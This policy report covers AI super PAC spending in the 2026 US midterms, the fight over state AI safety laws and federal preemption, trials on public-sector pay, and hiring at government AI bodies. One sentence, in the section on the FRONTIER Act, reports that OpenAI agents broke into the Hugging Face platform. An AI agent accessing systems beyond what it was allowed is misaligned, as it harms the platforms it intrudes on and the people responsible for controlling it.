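AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on congressional races by 6 November, according to Gage, who used *Transformer*'s tracker of federal filings. Groups that want stronger regulation spent $44.4 million of that, and those that want lighter regulation spent the other $27.9 million. White's tracker gives a higher total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The trackers may include different groups or count filings from different days, and neither figure includes the final reports, which were due on 3 December.

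The AI groups' spending was well under half of the crypto industry's $170 million. It was about 2 percent of the $3.69 billion that outside groups reported spending on all House and Senate races, a total from Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). A sum that small is unlikely to have affected which party controls Congress, but it could have decided a few primaries.

The side asking for stronger rules spent more. Much of the difference comes from the New York race, where it spent $19 million on a candidate who lost. Counting Meta's state campaigns would narrow or reverse the gap, depending on how much of its planned $65 million the company spent.

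### Whether the spending made AI a bigger issue

Several people on the losing side in New York argued that the money had at least raised AI's profile. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026), based on searches of broadcast captions and online advertising libraries, offers some support. It lists 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns or their allies had run advertisements about technology companies, data centres or online safety since July. It says Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024.

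The group behind these figures campaigns against large technology companies, and its search terms were broad, including "surveillance" and "kids online". It doesn't say whether it searched the earlier elections the same way. The rise is probably still real, because search terms alone are unlikely to produce such a large difference.

Super PACs were a minor theme in those advertisements, most of which blamed technology companies for rising living costs or accused Republicans of favouring companies that had given money to Trump. Electricity bills and local fights over data centres would have been issues even without AI super PACs. The clearest evidence of the networks' own effect is the advertisements that attacked candidates for taking their support, as in South Carolina and in North Carolina's 1st district.

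Voters seemed to care more about AI by November. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is hard to compare with the survey that ranked AI 29th, because people often agree that something mattered when asked about it directly, and the exit poll combined AI with data centres. Ballot results are better evidence, and voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. But a person who objects to a data centre nearby may have no view on how the government should regulate AI models.

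Guardrails Alliance commissioned a Data for Progress poll in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio in which about three-quarters of likely voters said they would be less likely to back a candidate supported by an AI super PAC. Most voters never learn which groups support a candidate, so the poll is mainly useful for judging how well attacking a candidate over that support might work.

### Plans for 2028

All three camps say they will continue. After the election, Leading the Future said it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show who really cares. In October, a Public First spokesman claimed that its rival's biggest backers were walking away, and Public First later called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Carson said, "We showed our might." Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money "politically toxic", which would mean persuading candidates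 to refuse support from networks like Leading the Future.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one it ran against Bores.

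## The contest over state AI laws and federal preemption

The two AI super PAC networks disagreed about how long states should keep writing their own rules for AI companies, a question the industry had been fighting over since 2024. Many companies want federal preemption, a national law or order that stops states from enforcing their own rules on a subject. Legislatures publish successive drafts of their bills, and some companies' letters about them are public, so readers can compare what a company asked for with what changed.

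### One rule or fifty

A developer offers the same model in every state and can't easily build a different version for each, so the strictest state may end up setting the rule for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there. Complying with many laws also costs a start-up relatively more than it costs Google. Some supporters of regulation accept part of this argument. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it called federal rules preferable to "a patchwork of state regulations" but added that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted.

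The states' main argument is that Congress has passed no comparable law. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind both of the state's main AI safety bills, complained of Congress's "continuing paralysis" on technology, according to his office. State laws also give Congress a model, and the federal drafts of 2026 copied from them.

### California's SB 1047

Wiener's SB 1047 covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for repeat offences.

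OpenAI, Google, Meta and eight California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

In a July letter to the legislature, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if lawmakers made a long list of changes. It wanted companies to decide what went into their safety plans and to publish them. The state would punish companies that failed to publish a plan or lied about it. If a catastrophe happened, a company with a poor plan would be more likely to be liable.

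Anthropic also asked lawmakers to drop the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have advised on safety standards. One of its reasons was that state agencies had no "firsthand experience developing frontier models" (the most advanced ones). That was probably true, but the state could have hired people with that experience. In the letter, Anthropic used the government's lack of expertise as an argument for less regulation, which can weaken rules in a different way from the information subsidy.

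Wiener removed the division in August 2024, and the final bill replaced it with a smaller board. Anthropic then wrote that parts of the bill could "meaningfully improve" society's ability to prevent serious risks, though it still objected to how the audits would work. The legislature passed the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported his argument that a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". That reason doesn't fit his decision a year later to sign SB 53, which covers models above the same computing threshold and puts its main duties only on the richest developers.

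Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic uses. This objection fits better with SB 53, which sets hardly any standards. The companies had been saying something close to this, but members of Congress and some academics had made similar points. The veto is therefore compatible with industry influence but isn't good evidence of it.

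### How SB 53 became narrower

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured requiring companies to disclose more about their models.

SB 53 follows that approach. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Lawmakers cut the bill further between July and September 2025, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded why: the changes were made "to address opposition concerns". They included:

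- removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raising the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million a year
- cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections
- letting companies keep risk assessments of models they use internally out of public view

This is the clearest evidence in the California case that opponents changed a law. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet wanted amendments. Anthropic, labour unions and AI safety groups supported it. The committee did not record which opponent asked for which change.

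The expert group's report doesn't explain why the audits were dropped, because it discussed independent evaluation as well as disclosure. Fear of another veto might explain it. Wiener had already lost one bill and may have cut the second to suit Newsom as much as the companies, although lobbying may have influenced Newsom's views. Leading the Future launched while the bill was changing, but there is no evidence that its money frightened legislators.

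Several parts of SB 53 closely match Anthropic's letter about the earlier bill. Companies choose what goes into their own plans and may publish redacted versions if they keep the originals for five years. The law excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Companies must report incidents within 15 days, which Anthropic had requested in place of 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. But SB 53 has no version of the liability clause that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal and had offered in exchange for this flexibility.

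The match doesn't prove that the letter was the source, since several companies already published plans of this kind and Wiener could have copied their practice. But legislatures depend on companies for details like the reporting deadline. Anthropic said its experience showed that a 72-hour deadline would distract people dealing with an incident, and a legislator without technical staff has little way to check this.

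California's legislature has specialist committee staff, and their analysis of SB 53 is long and mostly careful. But it mistakenly described SB 1047's threshold as a number of operations "per second", an error that did not get into the law. Operations per second measure a computer's speed, whereas the threshold counts all the operations used to train a model.

A more consequential gap is that only the legislature can change which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version gave the attorney general that power, but the final version only requires the state's technology department to recommend changes each year. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model may need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the law could become outdated unless legislators understand the recommendations and find time to act on them.

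### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were the state senator Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future later targeted in Manhattan. Like SB 1047, the bill would have stopped companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Industry groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it, arguing that it would drive AI companies away and add to the patchwork of state laws.

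Hochul signed it in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The table compares the four texts, which all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed, with agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
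| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 30% of computing cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

Hochul's stated reason was that the two states should share a benchmark, a reasonable aim even for someone who wants strict rules. But the states could also have reached a common standard if California had tightened its law. Once California had passed the weaker version, the argument for consistency helped the industry in New York.

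The sponsors kept some of what they wanted. New York still requires a report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The amended law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Anthropic had at least helped persuade California not to create a similar body. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed version.

### The 99–1 vote

The industry's attempt to stop state AI laws altogether went badly. In May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had.

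Large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for the proposed ban on state AI laws. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it. Senate rules for budget bills require each provision to affect spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money. Cruz then offered Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and musicians. Blackburn accepted, but changed her mind a day later and moved to delete the ban. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

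The margin of the vote exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Even Cruz voted to delete it, since it was clearly going to fail. A better measure is that its supporters couldn't find a majority even for the compromise. Still, the industry lost publicly on the issue it cared about most, even though Republicans controlled both chambers and the president favoured the ban.

The AI super PACs did not exist at the time of the vote, so it is evidence about lobbying rather than election spending. The next attempt came in November 2025, after they had launched, when House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December after objections from both parties. Leading the Future had by then announced more than $100 million in funding, so the threat of heavy spending was not enough to get the provision passed.

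In both cases, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to a bill that members would find hard to vote against. This is a sensible strategy for an industry whose position is unpopular. It nearly worked in the House, where few members seem to have noticed the provision, but it failed once governors and child safety groups drew attention to the provision.

### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the order relied on lawsuits and money. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to federal broadband funds left over after networks were built, an approach much like Cruz's.

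Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

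Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The federal government may therefore have weakened a state law without winning a case or passing a statute. But Polis had expressed doubts about the original law the day he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once under pressure from local businesses. The lawsuits probably added urgency to a change that many people in Colorado already wanted. By contrast, Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week after the executive order. A state with fewer doubts about its law could ignore the threat, at least for a while.

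### The Obernolte and Trahan bills

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have made the main requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, national, and barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

Some of the state rules the draft would have removed had little to do with catastrophic risk. One was California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the law burdens start-ups and open-source developers because it applies to companies of every size. But removing the law would also have freed the largest companies from it, and Congress could have exempted only the small ones instead. The draft would also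 have replaced part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video with voluntary standards.

Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that the draft split House Democrats. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal proposal so far on frontier safety, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

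In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more members from each party. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. California's training-data law would probably survive under that wording.

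Here, outside groups that wanted stronger rules seem to have changed the text. In a comment published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who had criticised the June draft, credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the improvements. Groups other than companies can therefore influence drafting, but the ones here had to notice the problem and have someone who could suggest new wording.

The July bill also dropped the draft's protections for employees of AI companies who report wrongdoing, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that employees could still report incidents through a channel open to the public, but "they just can't keep their job afterward". The sponsors' summary of the bill does not explain the change. A company may have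 requested it, the sponsors may have disagreed about the protections, or they may plan to put them in a separate bill. A separate bill is possible because Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as part of the wider framework.

The bill would regulate AI companies more strictly than state laws do in some ways. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), violating its reporting rules could cost a company $1 million a day, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that neither California nor New York has. Events may explain these provisions better than lobbying does. Bullock traces a change of attitude in the Trump administration to April 2026, when Anthropic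 announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, asked in August for rules on containing models after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Both versions rely on private "independent verification organizations", which the government would license to judge whether the largest developers manage their risks well enough. Trahan's office argued that private bodies are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The arrangement would move much of the technical judgment out of government, and developers would hire the organisations that assess them. The sponsors evidently saw the danger, because the July bill would require the GAO to report every year on whether the organisations are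 independent of the industry.

Government would still need people who could supervise them. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which had a budget of $15 million. It would also have let the center pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The summary of the July bill includes neither provision and gives the work to a new under secretary of commerce.

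### Where the law stood in December 2026

Congress had still not preempted state AI laws by the start of December 2026. SB 53 had been in force since January, and the RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC statement remained a proposal. In September, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announced a campaign to get the House to act, but the FRONTIER Act had not become law. Like the Clarity Act, it will lapse on 3 January unless both chambers pass it first.

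The elections have already changed its likely successor. On 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a new outline that proposed "floor preemption", in which the federal law would override weaker state rules but let states keep stricter ones. Companies would then have to follow the strictest state again, the problem preemption was meant to solve for them. The shift owes more to which party won than to the AI super PACs.

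A floor also requires somebody to decide which rules are stricter. That is easy for a reporting deadline, since 72 hours is shorter than 15 days. It is harder when a state and the federal government require different tests of the same model, because a judge or official would need to understand the tests to decide which one protects people better.

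## Whether higher pay attracts abler public servants: a randomised trial in Mexico

Governments could raise salaries to compete with AI companies for technical staff, but economists disagree about whom higher salaries would attract.

Higher public salaries might attract able people who turn down government jobs because they can earn more elsewhere. But people who take a badly paid public job presumably care about the work, and a higher salary might also attract people who don't, and who would work less hard or leave sooner.

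Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, worked out when each view would be right. In a simplified version of their model, a person takes a public job if

w + π ≥ v

where w is the salary, π is the value the person places on public service, expressed as money, and v is what the person could earn elsewhere, which stands for ability.

Suppose the job pays 4,000 pesos a month. Someone who could earn 5,000 elsewhere will take it only if serving the public is worth at least 1,000 pesos a month to them. If the salary rises to 5,000, the same person will take it even if public service is worth nothing to them. So if ability and motivation are unrelated, higher pay attracts applicants who are abler but less motivated on average.

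The result changes if abler people also tend to care more about public service. Suppose one person could earn 4,000 pesos elsewhere and would accept 200 less to work in public service, while another could earn 6,000 and would accept 600 less. At a salary of 4,000, only the first applies. At 5,500 the second applies too, which raises the average ability and motivation of the applicants. Finding out which case is more common requires evidence as well as theory.

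### The trial

In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 full-time, temporary community development agents for 167 of the country's poorest municipalities, some of which had serious drug violence. The agents were to find out which public services were missing and report back to the federal government.

The government advertised the jobs in 113 schools, mostly small community colleges, spread over 106 localities. Dal Bó and colleagues randomly assigned 65 localities to a salary of 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) and the other 41 to 3,750 pesos, so the higher salary was a third more. The advertised salary was the same at every school in a locality, which made it harder for people to seek out the higher one.

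In all, 2,254 people sat a three-hour exam that included a 12-question reasoning test and questionnaires on personality and attitudes to public service. The government ruled out the 379 with the lowest reasoning scores. It then chose at random whom to offer each job, within groups of candidates from the same region with the same salary and similar scores. Choosing at random made it easier to tell how much the salary affected candidates' decisions, because the candidates an employer would normally pick may also have the most offers from elsewhere.

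| | 3,750 pesos | 5,000 pesos |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per locality | 18.1 | 22.8 |
| Monthly earnings in previous job | 3,480 pesos | 4,299 pesos |
| Correct answers on the reasoning test, out of 12 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Did charity work in the past year | 60.5% | 50.9% |
| Accepted the job, of those chosen for an offer | 42.9% | 58.0% |

The right-hand column adds the estimated effect of the higher salary to the figure on the left. All the differences are statistically significant except the difference in the number of applicants.

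The higher salary attracted abler applicants by most measures, including previous earnings, reasoning, work experience and conscientiousness. It also roughly doubled the number of applicants whose last job had paid more than 5,500 pesos, a figure higher than either salary on offer.

The results for motivation are less clear. Applicants at the better-paid sites scored slightly higher, by 0.09 standard deviations, on a standard questionnaire about public service. They were just as likely to have volunteered in the past year but less likely to have done charity work. Because the questionnaire was part of a job application, applicants had a reason to sound public-spirited, perhaps a stronger one where the pay was better. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none. The trial is good evidence that raising pay by a third did no obvious harm to motivation, but the evidence that it improved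 motivation is weak.

Higher pay raised acceptance mainly because recruiters could reach more of the candidates when they called, three to four weeks after the exam. Some of those they couldn't reach had presumably found other work or lost interest. Few people turned the job down at either salary. Higher pay also made candidates more willing to work far from home. Among those whom recruiters reached, about 80 percent accepted a job less than 100 kilometres from home at either salary. Beyond 200 kilometres, acceptance fell to 25 percent at the lower salary but stayed at about 80 percent at the higher one.

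The trial shows that higher pay attracted people who appeared better qualified. It does not show whether communities got better service, because Dal Bó and colleagues did not measure how well the agents did the job.

### What an elasticity of two means

The labour supply elasticity is the percentage change in the number of people an employer can hire when it raises pay by one percent. It can be roughly calculated from the trial's figures. If 100 people apply at the lower salary and the employer makes offers to all of them, about 43 accept. At the higher salary, 126 apply and 58 percent accept, which makes 73. The employer gets 70 percent more recruits for 33 percent more pay, an elasticity of about 2.1, close to the 2.15 that Dal Bó and colleagues report. At that rate, an employer that pays 10 percent more can hire roughly 20 percent more people.

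Part of this figure is uncertain, because chance could explain the rise in applicants. If the higher salary attracted no extra applicants and only made people more likely to accept a job, the elasticity would be about 1.1, meaning that 10 percent more pay would bring 11 percent more recruits. Earlier studies of other jobs, which didn't randomise pay, produced estimates from 0.1 to 3.9. The trial also measured the response to a sudden pay rise that rival employers had no time to match.

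Even with an elasticity of two, expansion is expensive if everyone gets the raise. An agency with 100 employees earning $100,000 each spends $10 million on salaries. If it raises pay to $110,000 and grows to 120 people, it spends $13.2 million, so each of the 20 extra people adds $160,000 to the salary bill. It can avoid much of that cost by paying more only for the skills it is short of, but rigid pay scales make this difficult.

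### Trials in Uganda and Zambia

A trial in Uganda, unlike the Mexican one, found that advertising higher pay attracted less motivated applicants. For *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) worked with BRAC, a large non-governmental organisation that was recruiting women as part-time health promoters. Promoters visit households to give health advice and earn money by selling products such as soap and pain relievers. Their earnings vary widely, so BRAC could truthfully advertise different earnings for the same job. Some villages got leaflets advertising at least 7,000 Ugandan shillings a month (about $2), some up to 30,000, and some up to 200,000 (about $59).

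J-PAL's summary *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that the highest advertised figure raised average applicants per vacancy from two to three. But women who had volunteered in health before were less likely to apply when they saw it. Recruits from the high-pay villages were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years, and they did fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers, a main part of the job.

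Deserranno's explanation is that people who know little about a job use the pay to guess what it involves. Women who saw the highest figure were more likely to think the job was more about earning money than improving health. Some promoters may also have resigned out of disappointment, because the leaflet quoted the most that promoters earned, but disappointment can't explain who applied.

The Ugandan result is probably better evidence about advertising a little-known, semi-voluntary job than about government salaries. The highest Ugandan figure was more than 28 times the lowest, while the two Mexican salaries differed by a third. Applicants for a full-time government post also already expect a salary.

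*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia that varied the career prospects recruiters emphasised rather than the pay. The government was creating a new post of community health assistant in remote areas. Posters in some districts urged people to "boost your career" and mentioned promotion to nurse or doctor, while posters elsewhere asked whether they wanted to serve their community. After hiring, everyone received the same information about careers and trained together for a year, so later differences in performance should reflect who had applied rather than what they hoped to gain.

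The career posters attracted applicants who were abler but less public-spirited on average, as the sceptics would predict. But the people the government hired were abler and just as public-spirited. Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a version of the trade-off in Dal Bó and colleagues' model. Very able people have good alternatives, so those who apply for a modest health job must care a great deal about it. The less committed applicants were mostly among the less able, whom the selection panels tended to reject.

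The recruits from the career districts also made 29 percent more household visits, and the share of young children in their districts who were underweight fell by 25 percent compared with the other districts. This is the strongest evidence in any of these trials that how a government recruits can change its results. But the improvement depended on panels that could recognise ability, and a government that picked at random from the same applicants would have hired less committed people.

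Money may also affect existing staff differently than applicants. Voors, Humphreys and colleagues report in *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality* that financial incentives helped among agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone, with little loss of motivation, while changes to recruitment did not help.

Higher pay can also draw people into elected office. In *Pay Incentives to Run for Local Governments* (2026), Cerqua, Nocito and Pinto studied a large rise in the salaries of Italian local politicians, using differences in when cities hold their elections. More people stood for office, especially first-time candidates, although the effect varied from place to place. Having more candidates gives voters more choice, but it doesn't guarantee that the winners are abler.

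### Federal pay in the United States

Whether the US government underpays its staff depends heavily on their education. In *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024), the Congressional Budget Office compared federal employees with private-sector workers of similar education, occupation, experience and location. The table shows how far federal pay was above or below private pay.

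| Highest qualification | Wages | Benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +17% | +88% | +40% |
| Some college | +12% | +91% | +38% |
| Bachelor's degree | −10% | +44% | +5% |
| Master's degree | −17% | +28% | −4% |
| Professional degree or doctorate | −29% | +1% | −22% |

Public-sector employees with doctorates or professional degrees earned $62.30 an hour on average, compared with $87.40 for their private-sector counterparts. Generous pensions and health insurance make up for lower wages among public employees with bachelor's degrees, but not among the most educated, because private employers spend just as much on benefits for similarly educated workers.

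The gap is widest at the top partly because federal pay varies less than private pay. Ceilings limit the highest federal salaries, and most employees' pay rises with years of service, so managers have few ways to reward an outstanding specialist. Among employees with bachelor's degrees, the median federal worker earned more than the median private one, but the federal average was lower because the best-paid private workers earned so much more.

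The gap has also grown. In 2011–2015, federal wages were 24 percent below private wages for the most educated workers and 5 percent above them for workers with bachelor's degrees. CBO attributes most of the change since then to annual federal raises that were smaller than private wage growth.

Other estimates of the gap are larger. The Federal Salary Council, which advises on federal pay, estimated that federal salaries were 27.54 percent behind in March 2023, according to FedSmith's *New CBO Report on Total Compensation of Federal Employees* (2024). CBO, which compares similar people, argues that the council's method of comparing similar jobs can exaggerate the gap, because federal workers get promoted faster and so may have less experience than private workers with the same job title. But CBO leaves out stock options, which can be a large part of pay at technology companies, and its figure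 for the most educated is an average that includes doctors and lawyers. For AI specialists, the gap is probably much wider than 29 percent.

### Specialists who can earn several times more

The Mexican trial is encouraging for agencies whose salaries are close to the market rate. Its applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos a month in their last job, which is between the two salaries offered in the trial, and only 14 percent had a job when they applied. For many of them, the extra 1,250 pesos meant the new job would pay more than their last one instead of less.

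A similar raise would do much less to attract a specialist with a far better alternative. Suppose an agency pays $200,000 and an AI company would pay the same person $800,000. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, this person takes the government job only if public service is worth at least $600,000 a year to them. If the agency raises its salary by a third, to about $267,000, that threshold falls to about $533,000. Few people are likely to value public service at an amount between those two figures, so the raise might attract hardly anyone. An elasticity of two measured in one labour market can't be applied to another where the starting pay gap is so much larger. The companies could also raise their own offers in response.

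The same reasoning suggests that the few specialists who accept government pay are unusually committed, as the ablest applicants in Zambia were. Paying them more might still help to keep them. Hiring faster might be cheaper than raising pay, since the Mexican government lost many candidates in the weeks between the exam and the phone call.

Selecting AI specialists is also harder. A short reasoning test was enough to rank candidates for community work, and the Zambian panels could recognise a promising health worker. An agency with no AI specialists may struggle to tell whether a candidate is skilled or merely confident, so its first few hires matter a great deal.

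These trials also did not measure whether abler staff depend less on the industry they regulate. A specialist who joins from an AI company and expects to return may score well on the Mexican exam and still regulate a future employer leniently. The pay exemption for Britain's AI Security Institute is a closer comparison for AI regulators, although it is not a randomised trial.

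## Pay and hiring at the UK, EU and US government AI bodies

The UK, the EU and the US each have a government body whose staff test or regulate the most advanced AI models. All three compete with AI companies for the same small group of specialists, but they recruit under different rules. Comparing them therefore gives some idea of how much pay matters, although they also differ in budget, legal powers and politics.

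The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models and does research but has no regulatory powers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a Commerce Department unit, evaluates models' safety and capabilities. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

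| | UK institute | EU AI Office | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250, 90 of them technical (August 2025) | Over 140, about 40 of them in the AI safety unit (2026) | Budget would cover about 50 top federal salaries |
| Money | About $80 million a year | €46.5 million at the start | $10 million a year |
| Senior technical base pay | $126,000–$175,000 | $52,000–$109,000 | Federal scale, up to $195,200 in 2025 |
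| Who can apply | Nearly any nationality for many technical jobs | EU citizens | US citizens, as a rule |
| Power over companies | None | Can demand documents and access to models, and impose fines | None |

### The UK institute's exceptions

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, a rule that stops ministers and managers from giving posts to people they favour. The Civil Service Commission enforces the rule, but under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act it can make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them or to support a government employment scheme.

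The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute asked for help in 2024. The people it wanted to hire were used to companies that take about a week from application to first day. The department's business case argued that the institute's goal was urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it needed.

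The Commission responded with a pilot of "class approvals", which cover a type of appointment. The institute could hire a small number of people without open competition if the jobs were of an agreed type and candidates went through technical and behavioural interviews. It had to report regularly to the Commission, which monitored whether it met the conditions. As the Commission grew more confident in the process, it let the department make more exceptions, and it has since extended the approach to other organisations.

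This account comes from the regulator that designed the scheme, and it omits how many people were hired, how long hiring took and how long they stayed. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves only for Pay Band 2 (director level) and above. Most researchers are probably below that level, so the public has to rely on the Commission's own monitoring of exceptions at those grades.

Applicants for technical jobs at the AI Security Institute normally submit a CV and a short statement, take skills tests such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews, according to its *Careers* page. The institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, but its non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules.

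The class approvals changed how the institute hires people but not what it pays them. The institute pays technical staff more by adding an allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. In its 2025 job advertisements, a senior research post worth £125,000 to £135,000 combined a base salary of £68,770 with a technical allowance of £56,230 to £66,230. The allowance nearly doubles the researcher's pay without moving them to a higher grade, but it doesn't count towards their pension because the government's contribution depends on the base salary.

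The German MEP Axel Voss put the institute's staff at more than 150 around the end of 2024, and by August 2025 it had about 250. Its recruits include Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, now its chief scientist, and Jade Leung from OpenAI, who became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The class approvals can't explain the institute's early success in hiring, which came before it approached the Commission. Petropoulos and Reddel report in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that less than three months after its founding in 2023, the institute had hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI companies. A government that wanted the same result would probably need to copy more than the recruitment rules.

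### Hiring at the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has to use the European Commission's normal pay grades. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job advertisements offering between $55,000 and $120,000 in 2025. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are worth more than they look. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara told Transformer that people in almost any other sector would consider the salaries good, but that they "don't compete" with what AI specialists can earn. András Baneth, a consultant who advises on EU staffing, said the rigid scales leave little room to improve an offer to a private-sector candidate.

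Commission staff must also be EU citizens. This excludes most of the foreign researchers who work for American companies, as well as British researchers in London, where DeepMind is based. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that there are very few European AI specialists and that many of them move to the US or choose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels. The Commission is also under pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among its staff. Baneth doubted that any written rule requires this but thought politicians want it.

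Hiring takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, said that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Some candidates in the Mexican trial presumably did the same.

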